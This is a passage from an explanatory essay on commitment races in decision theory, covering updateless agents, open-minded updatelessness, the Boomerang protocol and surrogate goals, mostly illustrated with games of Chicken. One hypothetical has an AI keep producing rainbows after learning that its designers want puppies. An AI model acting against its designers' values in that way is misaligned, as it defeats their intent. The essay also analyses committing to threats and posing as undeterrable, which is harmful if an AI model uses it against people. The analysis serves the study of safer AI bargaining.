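
Philosophers had discussed a similar problem long before Wei Dai set out updateless decision theory in 2009. Game theorists often assume that a rational player expects the opponent to foresee whatever the player decides. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that this assumption would also justify a ridiculous rule: judging each strategy by how well it would do if the opponent foresaw it and gave the best reply.

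Gibbard (1992) replied to McClennen in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*. They disagreed about whether standard game theory implies the rule, but both thought the rule was bad because it tells players to act as if they were moving first when they are not. Gibbard notes that two drivers who both follow it die in a head-on crash.

With the running payoffs, a driver who follows the rule reasons that if she dares, the other driver's best reply is to swerve, which would give her 0. If she swerves, the other driver's best reply is to dare, which would give her −1. So she dares. The other driver reasons the same way, and both get −10.

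In the standard test that Gibbard defends, a player compares options while holding the opponent's move fixed. For A, daring passes if B is going to swerve, and swerving passes if B is going to dare. Daring therefore can't pass for both drivers at once, but A can't use the test to find out what B will do.

Gibbard traces the confusion to two meanings of "if I dare, the other driver will expect me to dare". It can mean that if A learns that it will dare, A can infer that B expected this, which is reasonable if A believes that B understands A's reasoning. It can also mean that if A were to dare, B would have expected it, whichever choice A's reasoning had been leading to. Only the second meaning would give A a reason to dare, and A is not entitled to assume it.

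He illustrates this with someone who is good at arithmetic and has won prizes of $58 and $67, but can collect them only by marking the right total on a multiple-choice test. This person can reasonably think, "If I end up marking $130, the total must be $130." Marking $130 for that reason would be wishful thinking, since the total is $125 whatever they mark.

Updateless agents need the second meaning to be true, and sometimes it is. In Macé and colleagues' example, the predictor would have expected something different if Alice had had a different policy. But if her opponent is another updateless driver who does not adjust to her policy, choosing it as if the opponent did adjust means following the rule that Gibbard and McClennen both reject.

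Gibbard's paper also gives a reason to doubt that two agents can always predict each other, even if each can read the other's program. He imagines robots playing ampeh, a game that girls play in Ghana. Both players clap and jump, and one tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid this. If each robot could predict the other in time, both would always succeed, which is impossible. So at least one must fail to predict the other, even if it can read the other's program. Mutual prediction is not contradictory in Chicken, since one driver can dare while the other swerves, but the example still shows that being able to read an opponent's program does not ensure that an agent can tell what it will do.

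### Deciding what a policy may depend on

Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, asks how an agent should choose its policy in the first place. An agent whose actions depend on more information can respond better to what it learns, but it also gives others more ways to influence it. So it has to decide which information its actions may depend on.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use, even though nobody is forced to act on what they know. What the agent has learned will affect that decision too. If A decides only after seeing that B has thrown out the steering wheel, A's best decision is to take this into account and swerve, so A loses its bargaining advantage.

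A keeps the advantage if it chooses its policy before looking, but it must then rely on its beliefs at that time. Suppose A's prior says that one driver in 50 is already bound and that the rest will respond to A's policy. A then expects to lose 0.2 points on average by always daring, compared with 1 point by always giving way. If one driver in three is actually bound, A loses an average of 3.3 points by always daring. A might have discovered the true figure by watching the traffic for a while, but a policy that doesn't depend on what A sees can't use that information.

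An agent could have both advantages if it knew in advance where each fact would help and where it would hurt. Soto illustrates this with the trillionth digit of pi. Suppose the stranger in the coin puzzle uses this digit instead of a coin. She asks Alice for $100 if the digit is even and may give Alice $1,000 if it is odd. Alice also expects to appear on a quiz show that will ask her whether the digit is odd or even, for a prize of, say, $300.

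If Alice works out the digit and acts on it everywhere, she wins $300 in the quiz but gets nothing from the stranger. If she never acts on it, she averages $450 from the stranger, judged by her prior, and $150 from guessing in the quiz, or $600 in total. The best policy is to use the digit in the quiz and ignore it when the stranger asks for money, which is worth $750. Alice can plan this because she knows about both encounters. Agents usually don't know which situations they will face or which facts they might learn, so they can't decide in advance when to use or ignore every fact.

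An agent can be updateless about some kinds of information and not others, so it has many options between acting on everything it learns and acting on nothing. Soto thinks agents may find useful patterns, such as subjects that are usually safe to learn about. He also mentions unpublished results by a researcher known as Diffractor, in which updateless policies are fairly easy to compute and do well in the long run. These results assume that not too much information is harmful to learn. Whether bargaining fits this assumption depends on how the other agents behave, which the agent is uncertain about.

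### Why thinking counts as looking

The same difficulty applies to facts that an agent could work out without observing anything. The leading theories of rational choice assume that agents know all the logical and mathematical consequences of what they know. Such an agent would know the trillionth digit of pi and could never learn anything by thinking. Real agents have to calculate such facts, and they may have reasons to put off doing so.

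If B's decision follows from B's program, A could work it out and be deterred without seeing B's car. Going through B's reasoning step by step would tell A what B will do, but Soto points out that much rougher thinking, even about the game's basic incentives, can reveal part of the answer. Suppose A first puts the chance that B dares at 2 per cent, then raises it to 10 per cent after reflecting that B has probably noticed the benefits of committing early. A's best move in the simultaneous game has changed from daring to swerving, although A has observed nothing new.

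An agent that wants to avoid being deterred this way could follow the policy that looked best before it did any such thinking. Decision theorists call this logical updatelessness. *The Commitment Races problem* identifies it as an especially important source of dangerous races, because Kokotajlo's consequentialists have strong incentives to make themselves updateless as soon as possible.

One way to build such an agent is to have it think for a short, fixed time and then choose a program that makes all later decisions. The program could be clever enough to work out the digit of pi for the quiz and still pay the stranger. But the agent has to choose the program using the beliefs it has formed by the deadline, and those beliefs could be very poor. Soto gives the example of an agent that has thought about commitment races for three seconds and can't tell what it would miss by committing to be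 aggressive. More time would improve its beliefs but also give it more chances to discover something that deters it.

According to Soto, functional decision theory does not settle how long an agent should think. Under the theory, an agent should act on its beliefs about how its reasoning is connected to other agents' behaviour, but the theory does not supply those beliefs. An agent that follows the theory but has not worked everything out can still race if its current beliefs favour committing without further thought.

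Yudkowsky responded to Soto's post by saying that updateless agents do not fear information. Soto conceded that describing them as scared of learning was a caricature meant for general readers. But an agent can still be wrong when it decides in advance which information to act on, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

Yudkowsky's point weakens the case that updateless agents must hurry. An agent that can reconstruct an earlier prior could keep learning and still act on that prior. But the prior has to date from before the agent worked out anything that would deter it. Two such agents may therefore compete to act on the earlier prior, even if neither needs to act quickly. The agent that has taken less into account is harder to deter but also more likely to be wrong about its opponent.

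### Agents that reason differently

Two updateless drivers might avoid a crash by recognising that they think alike. If A is certain that B runs the same procedure from the same prior, A can expect B to choose whatever A chooses. Each would get −10 if both dared and −0.5 if both swerved, so both would swerve.

A can have reason to swerve without being certain that B will make the same choice. Suppose A thinks that B will do so with probability c, and will otherwise swerve. A then loses 10c points on average by daring and half a point by swerving, so it should dare only if c is below 5 per cent. This is a strong argument for restraint between agents with even a modest reason to think they are alike.

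DiGiovanni doubts that agents can count on being alike in the way this argument requires. Two agents can follow the same decision theory but differ in how they model the situation, what evidence they notice about each other, and how they simplify their calculations. For example, the drivers with priors of 2 and 10 per cent used the same method but made opposite choices.

DiGiovanni thinks capable agents may not converge on one way of bargaining, even though they often converge on the most effective way to solve other problems. How well a bargaining method works depends on the opponents an agent meets, so agents with different histories, or different expectations about their opponents, may settle on different methods. Agents may also have to make important bargains before they are capable enough to converge.

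DiGiovanni adds that some successes in getting agents to cooperate do not carry over to bargaining. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players agree that they should aim for mutual cooperation, and a program that cooperates only with copies of itself can secure it. In Chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve, and the ability to make conditional promises doesn't determine which deal they should promise.

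StrivingForLegibility, the commenter who argued that updateless agents should not race, suggests that two programs could first try to agree on a joint plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who dares, which would give each −0.5 on average. If that failed, each would fall back on the commenter's policy of daring just often enough to deter the other. The commenter acknowledges that the first step works only if both have compatible ideas of a good joint plan. Soto also worries that looking for such a plan means thinking about what the other agent will do, which an agent in a commitment race may consider too risky. He accepts that the idea could work if the agents start out confident enough that others will do their part.

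Agents could also try to choose a plan as if they did not know who they were or what they wanted, so that their interests would no longer conflict. But there might be several equally natural ways to imagine this ignorance, each leading to a plan that suits some agents better than others. An agent could commit early to accepting only the way that favours it, and the race would start again over which way to use.

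### A fair policy and an unfair result

An agent may still hope to protect itself by demanding a fair share and sometimes refusing unfair offers, as Yudkowsky proposes. This makes it unprofitable to ask for too much, but it doesn't guarantee a deal. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units and each sincerely believes its fair share is 60. If one proposes to keep 60, the other accepts with a probability just under two in three. If each believes its fair share is 80 and the proposer asks for that much, the probability falls below one in four. At 90, it falls below one in nine.

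Agents could reduce these losses by adjusting their ideas of fairness when others keep refusing. Mikhail Samin's post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* extends Yudkowsky's rule to threats. A commenter on the post asks whether adjusting would make agents exploitable again, and adds that without any adjustment, the losses in complicated negotiations might be almost as bad as if the agents never gave in. Samin answers that an agent dealing with aliens probably should not adjust, and certainly not towards a split that treats the two sides differently.

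DiGiovanni objects that the rule protects an agent only if nearly everyone follows it or if opponents choose their policies in response to it. He sees no reason to be confident that opponents will respond to it. The agent itself doesn't choose its policy in response to its opponent's, because it doesn't want to be exploited, and the opponent may reason the same way.

In a 2026 discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, Samin's post came up as an answer to the problem. Samin argues in it that committing to threaten somebody who follows the rule makes no sense, so it shouldn't matter if the other side commits first. DiGiovanni replied that this is true ex post, for an opponent who knows about the rule, but that ex ante the opponent might have expected a different policy and committed on that basis. The commitment would then already be in place when the two meet.

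The rule is particularly vulnerable to this because its penalty for unfair demands is so small. If the responder accepts a demand for $6 out of $10 83 per cent of the time, the proposer averages only 2 cents less than with an equal split. If the proposer thinks there is more than about a 2 per cent chance that the responder accepts everything, demanding $6 looks better than splitting equally.

A responder could allow for such doubts by accepting only 75 per cent of the time. The proposer would then have reason to demand $6 only if they thought there was at least a one-in-three chance of meeting someone who accepts everything. But the responder would lose a quarter of the deals with people who honestly thought $6 was fair, up from about a sixth. How strict the responder should be depends on what proposers believe about responders in general, so this policy also relies on a prior.

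### Agents that pass for boulders

Samin has an answer to opponents who commit in advance. A commenter on the post observes that any sensible driver swerves to avoid a rolling boulder, because a boulder can't be deterred. Agents therefore have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders, or to avoid modelling other agents at all. Samin replies that updateless drivers would swerve for a natural boulder but not for an agent that turned itself into one because it expected somebody to swerve, whether or not it had updateless drivers in mind. If agents know this, they gain nothing by turning themselves into boulders.

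This requires the driver to tell the two kinds of boulder apart. It also doesn't explain why the agent that became a boulder would have known how the driver would respond. Another commenter argues that the target of a threat and the agent making it face much the same choice. The target benefits from always refusing if the threatener will respond by not making threats, and the threatener benefits from always threatening if the target will respond by giving in.

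Targets might have an advantage, such as an ability to cooperate with one another against threats, but the same commenter thinks other factors could favour the threateners. A target could also take a middle course, refusing more often when the threatener had accurately predicted its response than when the threatener had not. That would avoid some pointless clashes, but it would reward threateners for not trying to predict their targets' responses.

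A formal theory might settle who should give way. But when the first commenter asked whether Samin could derive the results mathematically, another participant recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem.

The remaining dispute is largely about what priors advanced agents will have. Soto agrees with StrivingForLegibility that if agents start out believing most thinking about cooperation is safe, they may be able to coordinate without trouble in practice. Soto reports that Yudkowsky considers it very likely that superintelligent agents will avoid commitment races. Soto replied that he had read no convincing argument that most of them would arrive at sufficiently compatible beliefs or ideas of fairness.

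## Revising a commitment after learning of new possibilities

The two updateless drivers who crashed in the previous section each had a prior that put too low a probability on the other daring. A prior can also leave out a possibility because the agent has never thought of it. To address this second kind of mistake, Macé and colleagues sought a rule in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) that lets an agent revise its commitment when it thinks of something new, but not merely because it gets bad news.

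### Being unaware of a possibility

A board game player who knows all the rules may still be uncertain about the opponent's next move, but a player who has missed a rule is unaware of the moves it allows and gives them no probability. The player may discover the rule only halfway through the game. Philosophers call such a discovery awareness growth.

Bayes' rule alone cannot handle discoveries of this kind, because it only shifts probability among possibilities the agent already has in mind. Suppose Alice always dares and is certain that any predictor she meets will foresee this and swerve. She then gives zero probability to seeing a predictor dare. If she sees one dare anyway, her updated beliefs are undefined under Bayes' rule, because calculating them would require dividing by zero.

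Alice could set some probability aside for "something I haven't thought of". This might make her more cautious, but she would find it hard to judge how dangerous daring would be under a possibility she can't describe. Many philosophers consider such catch-all propositions defective, and conclude that standard Bayesian theory can't accommodate awareness growth. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that this reasoning fails and that the standard theory suits awareness growth particularly well. Even with a catch-all, Alice has to decide whether to change her plan once a specific new possibility occurs to her.

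Commitment races make this problem worse, because an agent that commits earlier has had less time to think and has probably missed more. Macé and colleagues worry that an early AI system might commit to a demand before it has conceived of its counterparts' ideas of fairness. One of Kokotajlo's two AIs, for example, might have committed to the Nash solution without having come across the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

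### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to its plan. It never works against its earlier decisions, but it also keeps plans made in ignorance of something important. Sometimes the plan gives no guidance, as when a newly discovered rule forbids the planned move. The agent would then need a fallback, such as making the permitted move closest to the planned one.

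When an open-minded updateless agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had when it first became updateless, if it had known of that possibility. It then follows the policy it judges best by that prior, out of those consistent with its past actions.

This agent is still updateless about ordinary evidence. If Alice already knows that some drivers never swerve, meeting one does not change her prior or her policy.

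### A predictor that never swerves

Macé and colleagues illustrate the difference by adding a second type of predictor to their game of Chicken. The normal predictor foresees Alice's policy and responds to it, while the "crazy" one dares regardless. A crazy predictor could still be rational, since evolution might have given it a preference for crashing, or it might have misjudged what Alice would do. A driver who has already thrown out the steering wheel behaves the same way, so an agent that has never conceived of crazy predictors has also overlooked opponents that have already committed to daring.

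If Alice knows about both types from the start, her choice depends on p, the prior probability that a predictor is crazy. Always daring gets her 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, for an average of −10p. If her policy is to swerve when she sees a dare, both types dare and she gets −1, so she prefers this policy if p is above 1/10.

Now suppose that crazy predictors have never occurred to her. She expects to get 0 by always daring, so that is her policy. Then she sees a predictor dare, and it occurs to her that some predictors might do so regardless. (She could also suspect that her eyes had deceived her, but the example leaves this aside.)

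A closed-minded Alice dares anyway and crashes. An open-minded Alice first has to decide what p should have been. If she gives each type an equal chance, p is 1/2. Always daring would then have been worth −5 on average, so she swerves. Macé and colleagues call the equal split unrealistic. They suggest she might instead consider how evolution could have shaped the drivers she may meet and how often it would produce each type.

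The table shows how her choice depends on the prior she arrives at.

| What Alice does on seeing a dare | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if p = 1/2 | Average if p = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dares anyway | 0 | −10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Alice settles on p = 1/20, she dares even though the other driver is already coming straight at her. An updateful Alice would swerve at any value of p. Open-mindedness makes Alice's policy depend on how common crazy predictors are, not on whether she has just met one.

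### Putting the idea in Alice's head

A normal predictor can exploit this. It foresees what Alice will do if she thinks of the crazy type and what she will do if she doesn't. If thinking of it would make her swerve, the predictor dares so that she will think of it, and she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, the predictor would have swerved, she would never have thought of the crazy type, and she would have got 0.

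The trick works only if p is above 1/10 in her rebuilt prior. If p were 1/20, she would dare anyway, and a normal predictor that foresaw this would swerve.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if there is a type of opponent whose best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and against whom the agent's best policy after the discovery does worse than its old policy would have. Both conditions hold for Alice when p is 1/2.

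They define two kinds of open-minded agent. The ex ante optimal kind always follows the policy that looks best from its rebuilt prior. The unexploitable kind does the same unless changing its policy would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps the old one. When p is 1/2, the ex ante optimal agent swerves if it sees a dare, while the unexploitable agent dares.

No policy can be both optimal and unexploitable here, because Alice can respond to a dare only by swerving or daring. Swerving is better on average but lets normal predictors exploit her, while daring prevents this but is worth only −5. The same conflict can arise in other games when an opponent can reveal something that changes which policy the agent considers best. The change has to hurt the agent against that opponent but still be the best choice on average over all the opponents it might have faced.

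Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal kind because they think the other kind gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. In the example, Alice gains 1 point by refusing to be exploited if the predictor is normal, but loses 9 if it is crazy. If she thinks the two are equally common, she expects to lose 4 points on average by refusing.

Being exploited also leaves her no worse off than if she had known about both types all along. If p is 1/2, she would then have chosen to swerve from the start, and normal predictors would have dared. One of the post's authors later argued that open-mindedness only gives others a reason to tell an agent things it would have wanted to know from the start.

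### How to rebuild a prior

Whether Alice swerves depends on which side of 1/10 her rebuilt prior falls, so she needs a principled way to choose that prior. The economists Karni and Vierø developed a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which she should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities she already had in mind. If she thought one of them twice as likely as another before the discovery, she should still think so afterwards.

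This rule doesn't determine how much probability to give the new possibility. Alice could follow it and set p at either 1/20 or 1/2, although these values lead to opposite choices.

Keeping the old ratios can also be a mistake. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) examine whether this conservative approach extends to awareness growth. Macé and colleagues report that Steele, Stefánsson and the philosopher Anna Mahtani argue that it can't be a general rule, because discovering a new possibility may itself be evidence about the old ones. Suppose Alice thinks a bargaining partner is equally likely to insist on a fair share or to take whatever she offers. She then comes across an elaborate theory of fairness that had never occurred to her. If the theory's existence suggests that people care about fairness more than she had assumed, she should now think the partner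 is more likely to insist on a fair share than to take whatever she offers.

A complete solution would give a prior for any set of possibilities an agent might have in mind. Candidate principles include treating all possibilities as equally likely and favouring simple or natural hypotheses, though these are often too hard to compute. An agent might also discover that its old prior followed no reasonable principle. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the authors says the original proposal let an agent revise its prior for this reason, as well as when it became aware of new possibilities. But Macé and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether good principles exist for the hardest cases, such as assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims.

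Philosophers have explored a similar approach to belief. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, an agent updates its latest probabilities on each new piece of evidence. Meacham points out in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* that this can preserve old mistakes. If an agent misjudges Monday's evidence and then updates correctly on Tuesday's, its beliefs still contain Monday's error.

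The alternative is to start from an "ur-prior" and update it on all the evidence the agent now has, which removes the error. Philosophers disagree about whether an ur-prior is what the agent should believe without any evidence, what it believed at first, or its standards for judging evidence. Meacham favours a version of the last view, and lists learning about new theories among the problems that could motivate the switch to ur-priors.

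Open-mindedness concerns what to do as well as what to believe, whereas ur-priors concern only belief. But Meacham has separately proposed a theory of choice in which an agent follows the plan that is best according to its initial probabilities. If those are the probabilities the agent should have started with had it been aware of the possibilities it is aware of now, the theory is close to open-minded updatelessness.

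### Why a fixed prior can prevent learning

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives a broader reason for agents that use updateless decision theory (UDT) to revise their priors. An agent has to learn what situation it is in before it can apply any decision theory, and a fixed prior can prevent it from acting on what it learns.

Demski starts with a repeated version of the coin puzzle. The stranger asks Alice for $100 every week, always about the same toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the stranger would have given Alice $10,000 for each week in which she predicted that Alice would have paid. Judged from the prior, paying is worth $4,950 on average every week, so an updateless Alice keeps paying forever.

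By the hundredth week she has paid $10,000 because of something that might have happened but didn't. Demski expects many readers to have doubts by then, and perhaps more if the stranger uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Some commenters had no doubts, and one said that the repeated request is much like a single request for a recurring payment. Demski later acknowledged that the example works only for people who already share the intuition.

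Demski finds a second example more persuasive. Suppose Alice's prior gives some probability to her ending up in Lizard World, where lizards give $5 million to anyone whose policy is to act updatefully, including on Earth. Suppose also that paying the stranger is worth $4,950 to her on Earth. Even if the probability of Lizard World is only one in a thousand, the best policy according to her prior is to refuse to pay. If Alice is updateless, she still refuses after finding herself on Earth, whereas an updateful agent would stop considering the lizards once it saw where it was.

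An agent that starts with little knowledge needs a broad prior to learn, but a broad prior contains many strange worlds. A commenter suggested that worlds rewarding opposite policies might cancel out. Demski agreed that the essay had overstated the danger from such worlds, but thought it unlikely that they would all cancel.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes one remedy, in which an agent acts on beliefs that lag behind its evidence but eventually include any given fact it has learned. In year ten, Alice might act on everything she had learned by the end of year one. She would pay the stranger for a while, then stop. Demski uses this rule to show what ordinary updatelessness lacks, but does not claim that rationality requires it.

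Another idea is to treat the two outcomes of the toss as parties bargaining over Alice's policy. Suppose she has $500 and the stranger will ask her for $100 five times. The Nash solution is then the policy with the largest product in the table.

| Times Alice pays | Money if the stranger asks her to pay | Money if the stranger rewards her | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
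| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

Under this rule Alice pays twice. If she maximised her average instead, she would pay all five times and might be left with nothing. Demski presents the calculation as a rough sketch, and it assumes that Alice in each outcome has some claim on Alice in the other. In the original puzzle, Alice gains nothing from the deal in the outcome where she pays, so in that outcome she has no reason to agree to it.

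### Learning which prior is right

One objection is that an agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replies that nobody has proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. An agent with a broad prior may also see that the prior contains nonsense, and so decline to let it govern all its later decisions.

Demski illustrates this with a superintelligent AI that is supposed to use humanity's prior. The designers have narrowed the candidates to two priors but can't tell which is right, and acting on the wrong one could be catastrophic. They would want the AI to find out which is right and use it, instead of forever following the policy that looked best when the two seemed equally likely. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

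A commenter replied that an ordinary updateless agent could plan to investigate first. In response, Demski described an AI that thinks its designers are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Finding out which they value and then producing it is worth 95 on average, while always producing rainbows is worth 50, so the AI investigates first.

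But suppose that each set of values also applies, with equal weight, to the world where the other set is correct. Always producing rainbows now averages 100, because the rainbow values count rainbows in both worlds. Finding out first still averages 95. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that its designers want puppies. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors" and thinks they are hard to exclude from a broad prior.

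Another commenter objected that an agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe, since an opponent could exploit what the agent learns about its own prior as easily as anything else it learns. Demski answered that an agent could accept offers like the stranger's some of the time and get part of the benefit of both approaches. The commenter replied that the agent still has to choose one approach in any single encounter.

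This reply matters in a commitment race because a single crash may be irreversible. A rule that lets an agent learn eventually helps little if the agent crashes before the lag ends. An opponent that expects to meet the agent many times may also be able to hold out until the agent starts to give way.

### Clashes that open-mindedness does not prevent

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni accepts that open-mindedness helps an agent that committed to an incompatible demand only because it had overlooked another impartial way to divide things. An AI that committed to the Nash solution without knowing of the alternative could reconsider. But it might have chosen the Nash solution even if it had known, because that gives it the larger share.

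Open-mindedness also does not help two agents that have already considered everything relevant and still choose not to let their demands depend on each other's. For example, the two updateless drivers who crashed each knew that the other might dare, so neither had a reason to rebuild its prior.

Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that open-mindedness does not remove the conflict between learning more and keeping a bargaining advantage, though it helps identify partial commitments that look safer given what people now know about game theory. Soto notes that others still debate whether it could achieve more. A commenter defended open-mindedness as a standard for choosing policies, arguing that if an agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded would harm it, stopping can be the right choice by that standard. An agent that knows of no such reason has no good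 basis for expecting harm.

Another commenter on Soto's post would let agents act on anything they work out by thinking, but not on what they observe. This would give them no reason to avoid careful thought. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of learning. Even if all agents drew the line in the same place, some might still try to gain an advantage by ignoring what they had worked out.

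Kokotajlo objected more directly that agents could race to influence one another's priors. An agent could commit to an outlandish threat that its target had never imagined. When the target found out, it would rebuild its prior to include such threats, and might then conclude that it should have planned to give in. One of the paper's authors answered that a target that had known of the possibility from the start would also have given in. Kokotajlo did not find this reassuring, since people who give in to threats are exploitable even if they planned to give in. However, Kokotajlo allowed that a rebuilt prior may be harder to manipulate than ordinary beliefs, because familiar threats leave it unchanged.

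Agents might also decide to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues give three possible reasons: open-mindedness may take more computation, the agent may fear that it will later acquire beliefs or values it now rejects, or others may treat closed-minded agents differently. For instance, a closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate and so make a more effective commitment.

The last reason can recreate the commitment race. Suppose two drivers both plan to dare, and neither has considered that the other might be unable to respond. If both are open-minded and realise this in time, both may swerve. If only one is open-minded, that driver swerves, and if neither is, they crash. Closing one's mind is then like throwing out the steering wheel without looking. Either move benefits a driver only if the chance that the other driver has already done the same is below 1/19.

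## Delaying commitments, ordering what is learned, and making clashes cheaper

Open-minded updatelessness helps an agent only if it thinks of the missing possibility before the crash. Other proposals are meant to give agents more time to think, or to make a crash less harmful.

### Studying the safe subjects first

Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could reduce the risks of committing too early and of learning too much by choosing what to think about first. It would make one early, cautious change to itself so that it kept studying the world but put off thinking about what hostile or exploitative agents might do. Once it had found and adopted a good way of bargaining, it could safely think about its opponents.

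Suppose driver A wrongly believes that it would lose 2 points in a crash instead of 10, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B will dare. A then expects to lose 0.4 points on average by daring and 0.6 by swerving, so it would commit to daring. If A first studies what happens to cars in collisions, it learns that it would lose 2 points on average by daring, and plans to swerve. This makes A 1.4 points better off on average, without it having looked at B.

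Kokotajlo thinks agents could also learn from history. In some cultures, people could swear binding oaths and lost status if they broke them. Over time, such cultures developed ideas of fairness that helped people with different interests deal with each other. An agent could study how well these ideas worked, including between people from different cultures, before thinking about any particular opponent.

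The weak point is that safe subjects are hard to separate from dangerous ones. When A learns how bad a crash would be for itself, it also learns roughly how bad it would be for B, and so something about what B will do. Soto's warning that even rough thinking about incentives can deter an agent applies here. The agent must also make the change before it happens to learn too much about others, so it still has some reason to hurry. But two agents that both hurry to postpone thinking about each other do not clash, as they may if they hurry to make demands.

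The policy the agent finally adopts can still fail. Kokotajlo grants that an agent that has made itself impossible to exploit may suffer badly if others have already committed to harming anyone who resists.

### Acting on calculations but not on observations

A commenter proposed to Soto that an agent should act on what it works out but not on what it observes. The agent starts with a prior over what it might observe and revises that prior whenever it finishes a calculation. It then follows the policy that looks best from the revised prior, whatever it goes on to observe.

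In the coin puzzle, this agent pays the stranger because it learned how the coin landed only by observation. If the stranger uses the trillionth digit of pi instead, the agent refuses to pay once it has calculated the digit. With the earlier prizes, it wins $300 in the quiz but gives up the average gain of $450 from paying the stranger. The commenter accepts this loss, expecting such cases to be rare.

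In Chicken, agent A can hold firm when it sees B's steering wheel fly out of the window, but it swerves if it has worked out from B's program that B was always going to dare. B can exploit this by committing to dare before thinking about A. If two drivers who both follow the rule would both swerve, a driver does better by ignoring its own calculations only while fewer than one in 19 of the other drivers do so. The threshold is the same for throwing out the wheel blind, so the rule does not end the race unless nearly everyone follows it.

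The commenter suggested that an agent could recover some of the lost advantage by other means, such as building a second agent to carry out a commitment. Soto replied that the first agent would still have to choose that commitment before it had thought much. Soto also doubted that agents could tell calculations from observations, and the commenter answered that the agents could discuss the difficult cases.

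### Commitments that can still be withdrawn

The Boomerang protocol addresses the delay between making a commitment and learning of the other side's. Agents register their commitments in a public system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each one arrives. Commitments become binding only after a fixed period, as if a steering wheel that a driver had thrown away flew back after a minute, giving the driver a last chance to catch it.

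Before its period ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw its commitment. A cryptographic code fixes the decision without revealing it. Only an agent whose period ends later may make its decision depend on the other's.

Suppose the period lasts one minute and the cars will meet after three.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | A registers a commitment to dare, due to become final at 1:01 |
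| 0:02 | B, who has not yet seen A's commitment, registers the same one, due to become final at 1:02 |
| 0:53 | B submits a sealed decision: withdraw if A confirms |
| 0:55 | A submits a sealed decision: confirm |
| 1:04 | B reveals its decision |
| 1:07 | A reveals its decision, so A's commitment binds and B's lapses |

B then swerves. A gets 0 and B gets −1, whereas ordinary commitments would have cost each driver 10 points.

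B has good reason to submit that decision. If A confirms, withdrawing saves B 9 points. If A withdraws, B's commitment stands and B gets 0, the same as if it had confirmed unconditionally. Since A can't see the decision in time to react, B gains nothing by confirming unconditionally instead. A gets −1 if it withdraws, so it should confirm if it is more than 90 per cent sure that B has submitted that decision.

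Several of the rules are meant to prevent new races. The waiting period is fixed because agents who could shorten it would each try to end their own first. If B could show A that it had confirmed unconditionally, A would have to withdraw. Anyone who learns a decision before the deadline can therefore cancel the commitment, which makes it dangerous to reveal a decision to an opponent. Submitting a decision very early might also hint that the agent did not intend to withdraw, so a further rule could bar early submissions. The only remaining race is to register first, which is worth 1 point to the winner in this example and no longer leads to a crash.

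In a game as simple as Chicken, each driver could get the same protection without a waiting period by promising to swerve if they turn out to have committed second. But this promise has to specify in advance which commitments would clash. Kokotajlo's two AIs with different rules of fairness might not realise that their rules were incompatible until they had studied them, and the waiting period gives them time to do so.

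An additional rule lets agents improve on a hasty result. In the protocol's example, the driver who wins the road gets 10 points and the loser gets −20 for swerving into a shrubbery. While both commitments are still revocable, the second driver offers to stop, declare the first the braver driver and give them 1 point if they stop too. The second driver also lets the first make their decision depend on whether this offer is confirmed. If both go through with it, the first driver gets 11 points and the second gets −1.

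The first driver may refuse the offer, hoping for a better one, and the drivers could keep haggling until it is too late. The protocol therefore needs a deadline for new offers.

Boomerang's main weakness is that an agent can bind itself somewhere else. If B throws out a real steering wheel, nothing it registers will bring the wheel back. The protocol works only if commitments made outside the system are harder to make or less credible. Agents who make them could be punished, but this also harms the punisher. An agent could also announce its decision and give a trusted third party sole control over submitting it. An agent that expects many encounters might confirm recklessly to build a reputation. Anonymity would prevent this, but it would also destroy good reputations.

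The seal also does not hide a decision from an opponent who can predict it. If A knows that B never withdraws, A has to give way even if A registered first.

### Deflecting threats onto something harmless

The proposals so far try to prevent incompatible commitments. A safe Pareto improvement lets agents make the demands they would have made anyway, but reduces the damage if those demands clash. It is "safe" because it leaves no party worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The parties therefore don't have to agree on what is fair.

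A surrogate goal is something an agent makes its successor care about so that others will threaten that instead of what the agent really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version of the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann introduced the term in a blog post the next year, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

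Suppose B demands 1 point from A and threatens to do damage if A refuses. If B carries out the threat, A loses 10 points and B loses 2. A gives in four times out of five. On average, A loses 2.8 points and B gains 0.4.

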